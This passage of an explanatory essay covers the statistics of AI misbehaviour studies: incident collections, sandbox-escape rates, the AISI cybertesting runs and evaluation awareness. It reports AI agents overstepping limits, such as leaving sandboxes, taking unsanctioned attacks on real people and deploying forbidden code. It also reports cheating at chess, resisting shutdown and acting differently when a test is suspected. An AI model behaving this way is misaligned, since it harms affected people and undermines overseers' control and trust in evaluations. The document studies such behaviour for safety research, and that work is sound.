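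A register of experiments would fix much of the bias caused by selective publication. Researchers would enter each experiment, with its intended goal and probe, before seeing the result, and later record the outcome even if it was dull. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The register would still cover only the experiments that people chose to run, but readers could also count results that were never published.

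### Anecdotes and missing controls

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make a broader criticism of research on *scheming* in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not want. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

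Attempts to show that apes could learn language relied heavily on striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers did not work out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who initially hoped to succeed with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. With the full record as a denominator, the evidence for ape language looked much weaker.

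Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming often repeats these mistakes by relying on anecdotes and weak theory, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating its conclusions. They say the criticisms do not apply to every paper, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible.

In one of their anecdotes, OpenAI's model GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived the worker by claiming to be blind. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The story is evidence that GPT-4 could write a deceptive message, but it is hardly evidence of how often the model would attempt such a scheme unprompted.

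Summerfield and colleagues' point about controls applies even when a study reports a percentage. In one experiment, researchers counted how often language models cheated at chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim of frequent cheating. But the researchers' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. The numerator of a percentage calculated that way would be unreliable, even though the denominator, the number of games, is clear.

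Summerfield and colleagues also want comparisons with harmless versions of the same conflict. Suppose a model is told to finish a task and to allow its own shutdown, and resists shutdown in 10% of trials. If a model given equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend wavers just as often, the 10% may reflect confusion over instructions. If it wavers in only 1% of trials, the shutdown result needs another explanation.

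Researchers in the field have accepted much of this criticism. One who had worked on several of the criticized papers agreed that estimates of how often a model misbehaves need good controls, because instructions can easily produce almost any rate. The same researcher argued that a single sophisticated act can still show that a model is capable of something. In red-teaming, where testers deliberately look for failures, one failure also refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules.

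The two sides disagree more about tests that place a model in an elaborate fictional scenario, such as one in which it can blackmail an employee. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model acting out a role reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere, just as an actor's part reveals little about the actor. The other side replies that people mostly deal with one such role, the default assistant, so its apparent beliefs and desires matter for safety.

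This reply is convincing about what to study, but it does not provide a rate. If testers search 10,000 scenarios and publish the 20 in which the assistant behaved worst, the published failure rate could be 100% while the rate across all scenarios was 0.2%. Red-teamers have good reason to publish those 20, but readers need to know about the other 9,980 to calculate a failure rate.

### Searching social media for incidents

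Researchers can avoid artificial scenarios by looking for misbehaviour in ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 in which users shared their conversations with AI systems. They looked for scheming and for "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes acting against a user's intentions without hiding it.

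Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in the remaining posts from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

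| Stage | Number | The 698 incidents as a share of this number |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | 0.02% |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 0.38% |
| Reports that scored at least 5 | 895 | 78% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 100% |

The 0.38% figure counts each incident once but divides by all 183,420 posts, including repeated posts about the same event. It therefore doesn't measure the share of conversations that contain scheming, although the abstract makes it look that way by calling the posts transcripts. The sample is also skewed, because users tend to post a conversation when something surprising happened and the search terms favoured alarming posts. The figure also depends on the first screening, which was deliberately lenient. If the screening had rejected another half of the posts without losing any incidents, the figure would have doubled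 to 0.76% with no change in any AI system.

Calculating a rate per use would require knowing how many times people used these systems and how many incidents were never posted on X. Suppose there were 100 million uses over the five months. If users posted 1% of incidents, the 698 posted incidents would represent about 70,000 in total, or 0.07% of uses. If they posted 0.01%, the total would be about 7 million, or 7% of uses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that estimating a model's tendency to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which their method cannot provide.

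The numerator is uncertain too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring on 52 posts and found that Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the scoring works on typical posts, but it can't rule out rare errors, which matter in such a large collection. If the model wrongly gave one irrelevant post in a thousand a score of 5 or more, about 180 of the 895 reports would be mistakes. A check of 52 posts would probably not include any such error.

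The count also depends on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means clear evidence with some reservation, such as a partial transcript or a minor act. Requiring at least 6 would leave 182 incidents, and requiring at least 7 would leave 30, none of which scored 9.

### A catalogue of selected incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller collection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in mid-June 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention:

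- 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations.
- 24 came from public documents, including 21 from safety reports by the AI company Anthropic and 3 from a blog post by OpenAI.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating and, after a quick review, chose the 18 it considered most interesting for its catalogue. This is reasonable for readers who want to understand the worst behaviour, but it means that percentages within the catalogue don't describe cheating in general. Of the catalogue's 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involve both overreach and deception. If METR added the 80 or so other cheating solutions and none involved deception, that share would fall to about 20%.

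The catalogue also can't be used to rank companies. Almost half of the incidents came from Anthropic's reports, but this may be because Anthropic published more detail than its competitors. A company that disclosed nothing would appear to have had no incidents. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

METR could calculate a meaningful cheating rate for its own evaluations by dividing the number of cheating solutions by the number of attempts at the same tasks. This rate per attempt would still not measure the share of agents with a proxy goal, since a single model might account for most of the cheating.

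### Exposure

The missing quantity in these collections is *exposure*, or the number of opportunities for an incident to occur. Santoro explains that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting or detecting failures better, or there may simply be twice as much use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, likewise identifies three factors that raw counts mix together. They can be written as a product:

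reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Between the first and last months, the number of incidents in the posts on X rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use these smaller increases as a baseline for interpreting the rise in incidents.

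Incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.60% of the screened posts. More general discussion of AI misbehaviour is unlikely to account for the whole rise. If people had only been posting more about it, with the same mix of good and bad evidence, incidents should also have risen about 1.7-fold.

But the comparison can't show that agents became more likely to scheme. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, and people may have used them for longer tasks with more access to their files. Users may also have become better at capturing convincing evidence. If use tripled and the share of incidents reported doubled, reported incidents would have risen sixfold at a constant rate per use, so the observed 4.9-fold rise would mean that the rate fell by 18%. If use and reporting each grew by half, the rate would have slightly more than doubled. Discussion on X doesn't measure use, so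 it can't distinguish these possibilities.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which exposure data are available. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision and the total distance driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these records to check the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, ICML 2026).

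They applied the same rules to both sources, classifying each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare occurrence". The two classifications matched in 15.3% of 85 months, while chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

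A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Part of the failure comes from missing news coverage. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, although the official records had at least one collision in every month, so those 46 months could not match. Only 13 of the other 39 months matched.

Accounting for exposure can also change the direction of a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents in the database was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. Still, the rate can fall while the count stays the same, since four incidents in 4 million miles is a quarter of the rate of four in 1 million miles.

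Most AI systems have no unit of exposure comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to approximate exposure with the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular software projects, giving less weight to older bookmarks. This measures interest in the tools rather than the number of fakes. In healthcare, Santoro describes three possible denominators: an AI system's outputs, the clinical decisions it informs, and the patient encounters in which it is active.

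An AI agent's incident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose 100 people each give the same coding agent 50 tasks, every task takes 40 actions, and the agent wrongly deletes files 10 times, each time for a different person. The incident rate is 0.005% per action, 0.2% per task and 10% per user. An engineer looking for faulty actions would want the rate per action, while someone deciding whether to warn users might prefer the rate per user. None of these rates measures the share of agents with a proxy goal, because all 10 incidents involve the same agent.

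### From an incident to a goal

An incident is something an agent did on one occasion, whereas goal status describes what it competently pursues across situations. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, a user told Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive. The agent may have been pursuing a goal that its designers did not intend, but it may also have misunderstood the instruction or got a file path wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred, and that limited capability may better explain the most harmful incidents they found.

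Repeated incidents can suggest a goal worth testing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed that coding assistants often tried to deploy code after users had forbidden it, and suggest that the assistants may have acquired an implicit goal of producing code. This is a plausible proxy because writing code would usually help the user in training. To test it, a researcher could compare how an assistant behaves on many tasks where it must leave the code alone and on tasks where it must obey an equally strict but unrelated prohibition. If the assistant broke only the prohibition on coding, and did so competently and often, it would be reasonable to call the goal a proxy. If it broke both equally often, poor instruction-following would be the simpler explanation.

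How much one incident reveals depends on how often agents without a proxy goal make similar mistakes. Suppose 10% of agents have a proxy goal and misbehave in 5% of uses, while the rest misbehave by accident in 1% of uses. If someone picks an agent at random, uses it once and sees it misbehave, the chance that it has a proxy goal rises from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 36%

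That is a good reason to investigate, but the agent is still more likely not to have one.

An entry in an incident collection is weaker evidence, because it usually means only that the agent misbehaved at least once in many uses. An agent that errs once in 100,000 uses has a better than 99.99% chance of at least one error in a million uses. If a single incident were enough for the "proxy" label, nearly every popular agent would receive it, while a rarely used agent with a real proxy goal might not.

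## One frontier model tested in many scenarios

With a fixed set of tests, unlike a collection of incidents, testers know how many opportunities an agent had to misbehave. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems, and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did so in 3.3% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, in 39%.

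### Shares of scenarios and shares of agents

Each of these percentages describes one trained agent. The 3.1% is the chance that Mythos 5.2 goes outside the sandbox in a scenario picked at random from the test, so it doesn't mean that 3.1% of agents have a proxy goal. Turning the results into a share of agents requires a cut-off:

| An agent is flagged if it goes outside the sandbox in | Agents flagged | Share of agents |
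|---|---|---|
| Any scenario | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| More than 10% of scenarios | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| More than half of scenarios | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The precision of the percentages depends on the number of scenarios. If all three models faced the same scenarios once each, there must have been at least 359, the smallest number for which whole-number counts can give both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 360 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have gone outside in 11, Opus 5.5 in 12 and Mythos 5 in about 140. The one-scenario difference between the first two would be no reason to think either model is safer. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.2 would run from about 1.5% to 5.4%, far below the result for Mythos 5.

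That interval treats the scenarios as a random sample from some larger collection, but people choose which scenarios to write. Suppose a model leaves the sandbox in 30% of the tasks it can't finish inside it, and in none of the others. Its overall rate is 3% if a tenth of the scenarios contain such tasks, and 15% if half of them do.

The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking. If model A goes outside in 10% of impossible tasks and 2% of ordinary ones, and model B does so in 6% and 3%, then A's overall rate is lower than B's when a tenth of the tasks are impossible (2.8% against 3.3%) but higher when half are (6% against 4.5%). Reversing the gap between 39% and 3.1% would take a much stranger pattern.

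Testers who run a scenario more than once also have to choose whether to count scenarios or sessions. Anthropic's audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to the online notes *Section 4a*. If a model misbehaved in exactly one session in each of 100 scenarios, its rate would be 4.3% of sessions but 8.7% of scenarios.

Counting products would complicate the count further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they are two products but one trained agent. A single product can also contain more than one agent. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated that this would happen in fewer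 than 5% of sessions.

### 122 runs by seven models

Anthropic's sandbox test covered many scenarios, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with seven models and two versions of a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents in 10 of the runs took out-of-scope actions that affected real people or organizations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

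AISI reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all runs included an unsanctioned action? | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| What share of Mythos 5's runs did? | 9 of 43 | 21% |
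| What share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs did? | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| What share of the other five models' runs did? | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| What share of models took such an action at least once? | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| What share of the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5? | 17 of 19 | 89% |

The 8% average doesn't describe any of the models well. It is this high because Mythos 5 had the highest rate and supplied 35% of the runs. Weighting each model equally lowers the average to 3.4%.

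The 89% is a share of unsanctioned actions, not a failure rate. A failure rate per action would divide by all the actions the agents took. If they averaged 500 actions per run, that rate would be 19 in 61,000, or 0.03%.

The 29% depends on how many runs each model had. The other five models had about nine each, and a model with Mythos 5's observed rate of 21% would have no unsanctioned actions in nine runs about 12% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the rate for a model with nine clean runs is 28%, which is above 21%. AISI's data therefore can't show that each of the five is safer than Mythos 5, although the 44 clean runs together are good evidence that they are safer on average.

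The runs weren't fully independent either. AISI reports that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly one sustained line of activity by one agent. That agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and reused. If four of Mythos 5's nine runs went wrong only because of this material, the rate for isolated runs would have been 5 in 43, or 12%.

Even 43 independent runs would measure only one agent in one challenge. They show how reliably Mythos 5 behaves there, but almost nothing about other tasks. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

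At the other extreme, a very broad denominator can make a rate almost meaningless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It found the fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The rate across the wider set is 1 in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower.

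The models were no safer under the second calculation. A first-stage filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for review. The other 98% added to the denominator but offered little or no opportunity for this kind of incident. Searching widely was a sensible way to look for further cases, but estimating a rate is a different task.

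### From unsanctioned actions to a goal

A proxy goal could plausibly explain these unsanctioned actions, though not every unsanctioned action is a sign of one. The designers want an agent to complete its task within the limits they set, and the proxy is to complete the task by any available route. Training doesn't distinguish between these goals when no forbidden route exists or when nobody notices the agent using one. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to solve the challenge, which fits the proxy.

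It also fits a misunderstanding about what was allowed, since AISI hadn't told the agent to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this at AISI by recreating the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. That second result strengthens the case for a proxy, because a simple misunderstanding can't explain it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

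Still, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 original runs. Whether the model as a whole is labelled "proxy" depends on the cut-off, as it did for the maze agents that found the cheese in only some positions.

### One training run

None of these denominators is a number of seeds, because there is in practice only one Mythos 5.2. The computing power to train a frontier model costs so much that a developer would rather spend the money on a better model than repeat the training with a different seed. Outsiders can't repeat it because they lack the data, code and hardware.

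Testing Mythos 5.2 in more scenarios still gives a sample of one trained agent, just as running a single maze agent for more episodes does. Even if testers proved that Mythos 5.2 has the intended goal, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents trained by the same procedure that have a proxy goal would run from 0% to 97.5%.

Earlier models from the same company could substitute for seeds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that experience with previous Anthropic models suggests the current ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. This argument relies on a base rate whose denominator is the number of earlier models.

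The argument has some force, but it rests on few models. If ten earlier models were all free of such misalignment, and all came from essentially the same procedure, the 95% upper limit on its frequency would still be 26%. Tests of the earlier models might have missed the misalignment, and it is doubtful that the procedure stayed the same, since the sandbox results fell from 39% to 3.1% in five months. Anthropic also argues from how it trained the current models and from its tests of them, and it acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

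### Tests that may resemble training

Outsiders can't check whether a test is off-distribution if they don't know what the training data contained. A *system card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, usually only summarizes the training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for Mythos 5.2 and those for previous models, so readers can't use the summary to work out why Mythos 5.2 stays inside the sandbox much more often than Mythos 5 did.

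Anthropic may have changed what the model pursues in general, or it may have trained the model on scenarios very similar to those in the test. In the second case, the model would have learned to stay inside in such situations but might behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that 300 of the 360 scenarios closely resembled training and Mythos 5.2 stayed inside in all of them. Its 11 failures would then all have come from the other 60 scenarios, and its failure rate on scenarios unlike training would be 18%, compared with 3.1% overall.

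Training on such scenarios would be a good way to improve the model. Adding distinguishing levels had the same purpose in the maze experiments, and it worked. But the maze researchers knew which levels were in the training set, so they could test on others. Anthropic could similarly report separate results for Mythos 5.2 on scenarios that resemble its training data and on scenarios that don't.

### When a model suspects a test

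A model might also behave better because it suspects that someone is testing it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they suspected a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and neither shows that the model changed its behaviour. The figure covers only AISI's tests, so it doesn't show how often the model considers this possibility in ordinary use.

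Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence about what it does when it suspects nothing. If 1,000 test cases contain no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is about 0.3%. But if only the 40 cases without suspicion resemble ordinary use, the limit for ordinary use is about 7%.

The sandbox result could hide a similar gap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too. If it went outside in 2% of the scenarios where it was suspicious and in 30% of the others, the overall rate would be

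0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% = 3.1%

This matches the published figure, but so does a rate of 3.1% in both kinds of scenario. If the first pattern holds, the effect on users depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. It would go outside in 4.8% of comparable situations if it suspects a test in 90% of ordinary tasks, and in 28.6% if it suspects one in only 5%.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator reviewed each transcript using interpretability tools, which give partial access to a model's internal states, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5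 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96% because the figures come from different tests and the audit used a stricter criterion.

Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticizes the system card for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Contrary to the common assumption that a suspicious model behaves better, Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them. A test could therefore overstate how often a model would do harm in a setting it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure. This seems right as a reason to investigate, because Mythos 5's justifications were invalid and it also attacked when it said the people were real, but it isn't enough to infer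 how often a model would behave badly elsewhere from how often it does so in a simulation.

The direct way to measure the effect of suspicion is to run matched pairs of scenarios that differ only in how much they look like tests. If a model went outside the sandbox in 3% of the obvious tests and 3% of the realistic versions, suspicion would matter little. The comparison works only if the realistic versions arouse less suspicion, which is hard to achieve when the model's output mentions a possible test almost every time.

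### Correcting for imperfect probes

Suspicion of tests is one reason a probe can miss a proxy goal. Researchers who have tested a whole population of agents can correct for the probe's mistakes if they know its sensitivity, defined earlier, and its *specificity*, the chance that it does not flag an agent without a proxy goal.

Flagged agents come from two groups. Some have a proxy goal and the probe catches them, while others don't have one and the probe flags them by mistake:

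flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if a probe flags 10% of agents and has 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the true share with a proxy goal is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.48, or about 17%. Out of 1,000 agents, about 167 have a proxy goal, and the probe catches 83 of them. It also wrongly flags 17 of the other 833, for a total of 100 flags.

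The same 10% can correspond to very different true shares:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the probe flags 10% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 9% |
| 50% | 98% | 17% |
| 20% | 98% | 44% |
| 10% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 0% |

If there are no false alarms, specificity is 100% and the formula becomes

true share = flagged share / sensitivity

If the probe raises no false alarms, the true share is at least as large as the flagged share, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. If nobody knows the sensitivity, the probe provides only that lower bound. With 10% flagged, the true share could be anything from 10% (if the probe catches every proxy agent) to 100% (if it catches one in ten). If false alarms are possible, the true share could also be smaller than the flagged share, as in the last row of the table, where every flagged agent is a false alarm.

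The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the probe flags 10 of 100 agents, the 95% interval for the flagged share is about 5% to 18%. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, the interval for the true share is about 6% to 33%, even if both rates are known exactly.

Researchers could estimate the probe's sensitivity by training agents to have a known proxy goal and checking how many it flags. If it flagged 40 out of 50, the estimate would be 80%, and a flagged share of 10% with no false alarms would imply a true share of 12.5%. But deliberately planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. If the probe caught only 20% of the accidental ones, the same flagged share would imply a true share of 50%.

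Running more scenarios makes a proxy goal more likely to be detected but also adds false alarms, as it did with the moved coin. Over 100 independent scenarios, an agent with a 4% chance of revealing its proxy goal in each would fail at least once 98% of the time. An agent with no proxy goal but a 1% chance of failing by accident in each would fail at least once 63% of the time.

Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is a share of scenarios, not agents, so it can't be entered in the correction as the flagged share. A single agent is either flagged or not, which makes the flagged share 0% or 100%, and with the error rates in the worked example the formula gives −4% or 204%. The useful calculation for a single agent is to update a base rate with the probe's result, as after a single incident. If 17% of comparable agents have a proxy goal, a flag from this probe raises the chance that the agent has one to 83%, and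 a clean result lowers it to 9%. If only 1% of them do, a flag raises the chance to 20%.

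## Deployed agents that nobody has probed

Few agents in commercial use have as many published test results as Mythos 5.2. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

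### How the Index selected 30 products

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and then screened them. To enter the Index, published in February 2026, a product had to meet every requirement in two groups and at least one in a third:

- Agency (all required): it works with little supervision, plans towards broad goals, can change things outside the conversation, and handles varied tasks.
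- Impact (one required): it attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several lists of leading AI companies.
- Practicality (all required): it is open to the public, works without programming, and is not limited to one field.

These rules exclude agents that companies use only internally, as well as tools that can only write code. The final 30 are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

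The researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents and ran no tests of their own. They wrote "None" when they confirmed that something did not exist and "None found" when they could find no public information about it. They asked the developers for corrections but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30.

The number of tested products depends on what counts as a test:

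| What counts | Products | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has published internal safety results | 5 | 17% |
| The developer has published a safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 | 13% |
| Public documents describe testing by a third party | 3 | 10% |

The four products in the middle row are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index website lists all four among the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy. The most autonomous agents therefore have better coverage (31%) than the rest, but nine of the 13 still have no published safety evaluation.

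### Why two editions do not make a trend

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems available at the end of 2024 and found public internal safety evaluations for 5 of them, or 7.5%. A year later the figure was 5 of 30, or 17%, so the disclosure rate seems to have more than doubled.

But the numerator is 5 in both years, so the whole increase comes from the smaller denominator. If Casper and colleagues had left out 37 systems without published evaluations, they would also have reported 17%, without any change in what developers did.

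The later entry rules favour large companies, and a few such companies produced most of the published safety testing. The earlier edition had no threshold for searches or company value. It also accepted agents for specialized work such as robotics, and 18 of its 67 systems came from academic labs.

The questions also changed, with only 9 fields carried over unaltered and 16 added. External testing shows how much the wording can matter. Casper and colleagues found public external evaluations for 6 of 67 systems (9%). In the later edition, 3 of 30 products have documented third-party testing (10%), but 7 (23%) have at least some information about it. Disclosure of external testing therefore barely changed or more than doubled, depending on which later count is used.

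Anyone who wants a trend could apply one set of rules to both years, or follow the products that appear in both editions.

### What the published evaluations test

An agent can have a published safety evaluation even if nobody has probed its goals off-distribution. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent for compliance with its usage policies, resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards, made-up facts, fairness, dangerous capabilities and autonomy. For Claude Code, the Index cites the misuse section of the system card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. These tests are sensible, but an agent that refuses to help criminals may still pursue a proxy goal when an honest customer gives it ordinary work.

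Developers of office platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance with standards. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the methods nor the results.

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle customer complaints. The intended goal is to solve the customer's problem, and the proxy is to get the complaint marked as closed. During training, the two always went together. A suitable probe would include complaints that the agent can close but cannot solve. A security certificate does not show what the agent would do with them.

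Some developers of the 25 products without published results may have run excellent probes and kept the results private, so it would be a mistake to treat all 25 as unprobed. The Index measures disclosure, and the number of its products that have had a suitable probe could be anything from 0 to 30.

### Bounds for the unprobed share

Even when most agents are unprobed, arithmetic limits what the base rate can be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to missing data, starting with a 1989 paper. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the limits from the rule that a population's overall rate is the weighted average of the rates in its parts.

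Let q be the share of agents that researchers have probed, r the share of those with a proxy goal, and u the share of the unprobed agents with one. Then

base rate = qr + (1 − q)u

Researchers know q and r. Without further assumptions, u could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to each extreme gives

qr ≤ base rate ≤ qr + 1 − q

As in the earlier example with 100 agents, the range is as wide as the unprobed share, 1 − q.

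Suppose, generously, that the four products with published evaluations had all undergone suitable probes that made no errors, and that nobody had probed any other product. The answer then depends on the population and on what the probes found:

| Population | If none of the four has a proxy goal | If one of the four does |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 most autonomous products | 0 to 69% | 8% to 77% |
| All 30 products in the Index | 0 to 87% | 3% to 90% |
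| All 95 candidates | 0 to 96% | 1% to 97% |

The uncertainty comes from the products that have not been probed, so testing the same four more thoroughly would not narrow these ranges. A larger Index would not help either if the share of probed products stayed the same. With 400 probed out of 3,000, the range would still be 87 percentage points wide. Manski distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows.

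Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar calculation in the 1950s, later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. Manski answers that researchers should start with the widest range and then show what each added assumption contributes. He also warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

The case in which one of the four products has a proxy goal shows how much work an assumption can do:

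| Assumption about the 26 unprobed products | Base rate among the 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 90% |
| They are no more likely than the probed ones to have a proxy goal | 3% to 25% |
| They are at least as likely | 25% to 90% |
| They are exactly as likely | 25% |

The second row uses the assumption that Manski and Molinari made about COVID-19. For AI agents, the third row is at least as plausible, since companies that test carefully may also train carefully. The data are the same in every row, so someone who reports 25% as the answer is mostly reporting an assumption.

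Manski also describes a weaker assumption, that several groups share the same rate. Suppose researchers probe 8 of 10 chat agents and find proxy goals in 4, so the rate for all 10 is between 40% and 60%. They also probe 5 of 10 browser agents and find proxy goals in none, so the rate for those 10 is between 0% and 50%. If the two rates are equal, they must lie between 40% and 50%. Without that assumption, the range for all 20 agents is 20% to 55%. But chat and browser agents do different work, so there is little reason to expect equal rates.

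### What random selection would add

Researchers could justify treating probed and unprobed agents alike by choosing at random which ones to probe. Chance would then be the only reason for a difference between the two groups, and sampling error is easy to calculate. For the 30 products in the Index, if no probe finds a proxy goal:

| Products probed | Range if the selection was not random | 95% upper limit if it was random |
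|---|---|---|
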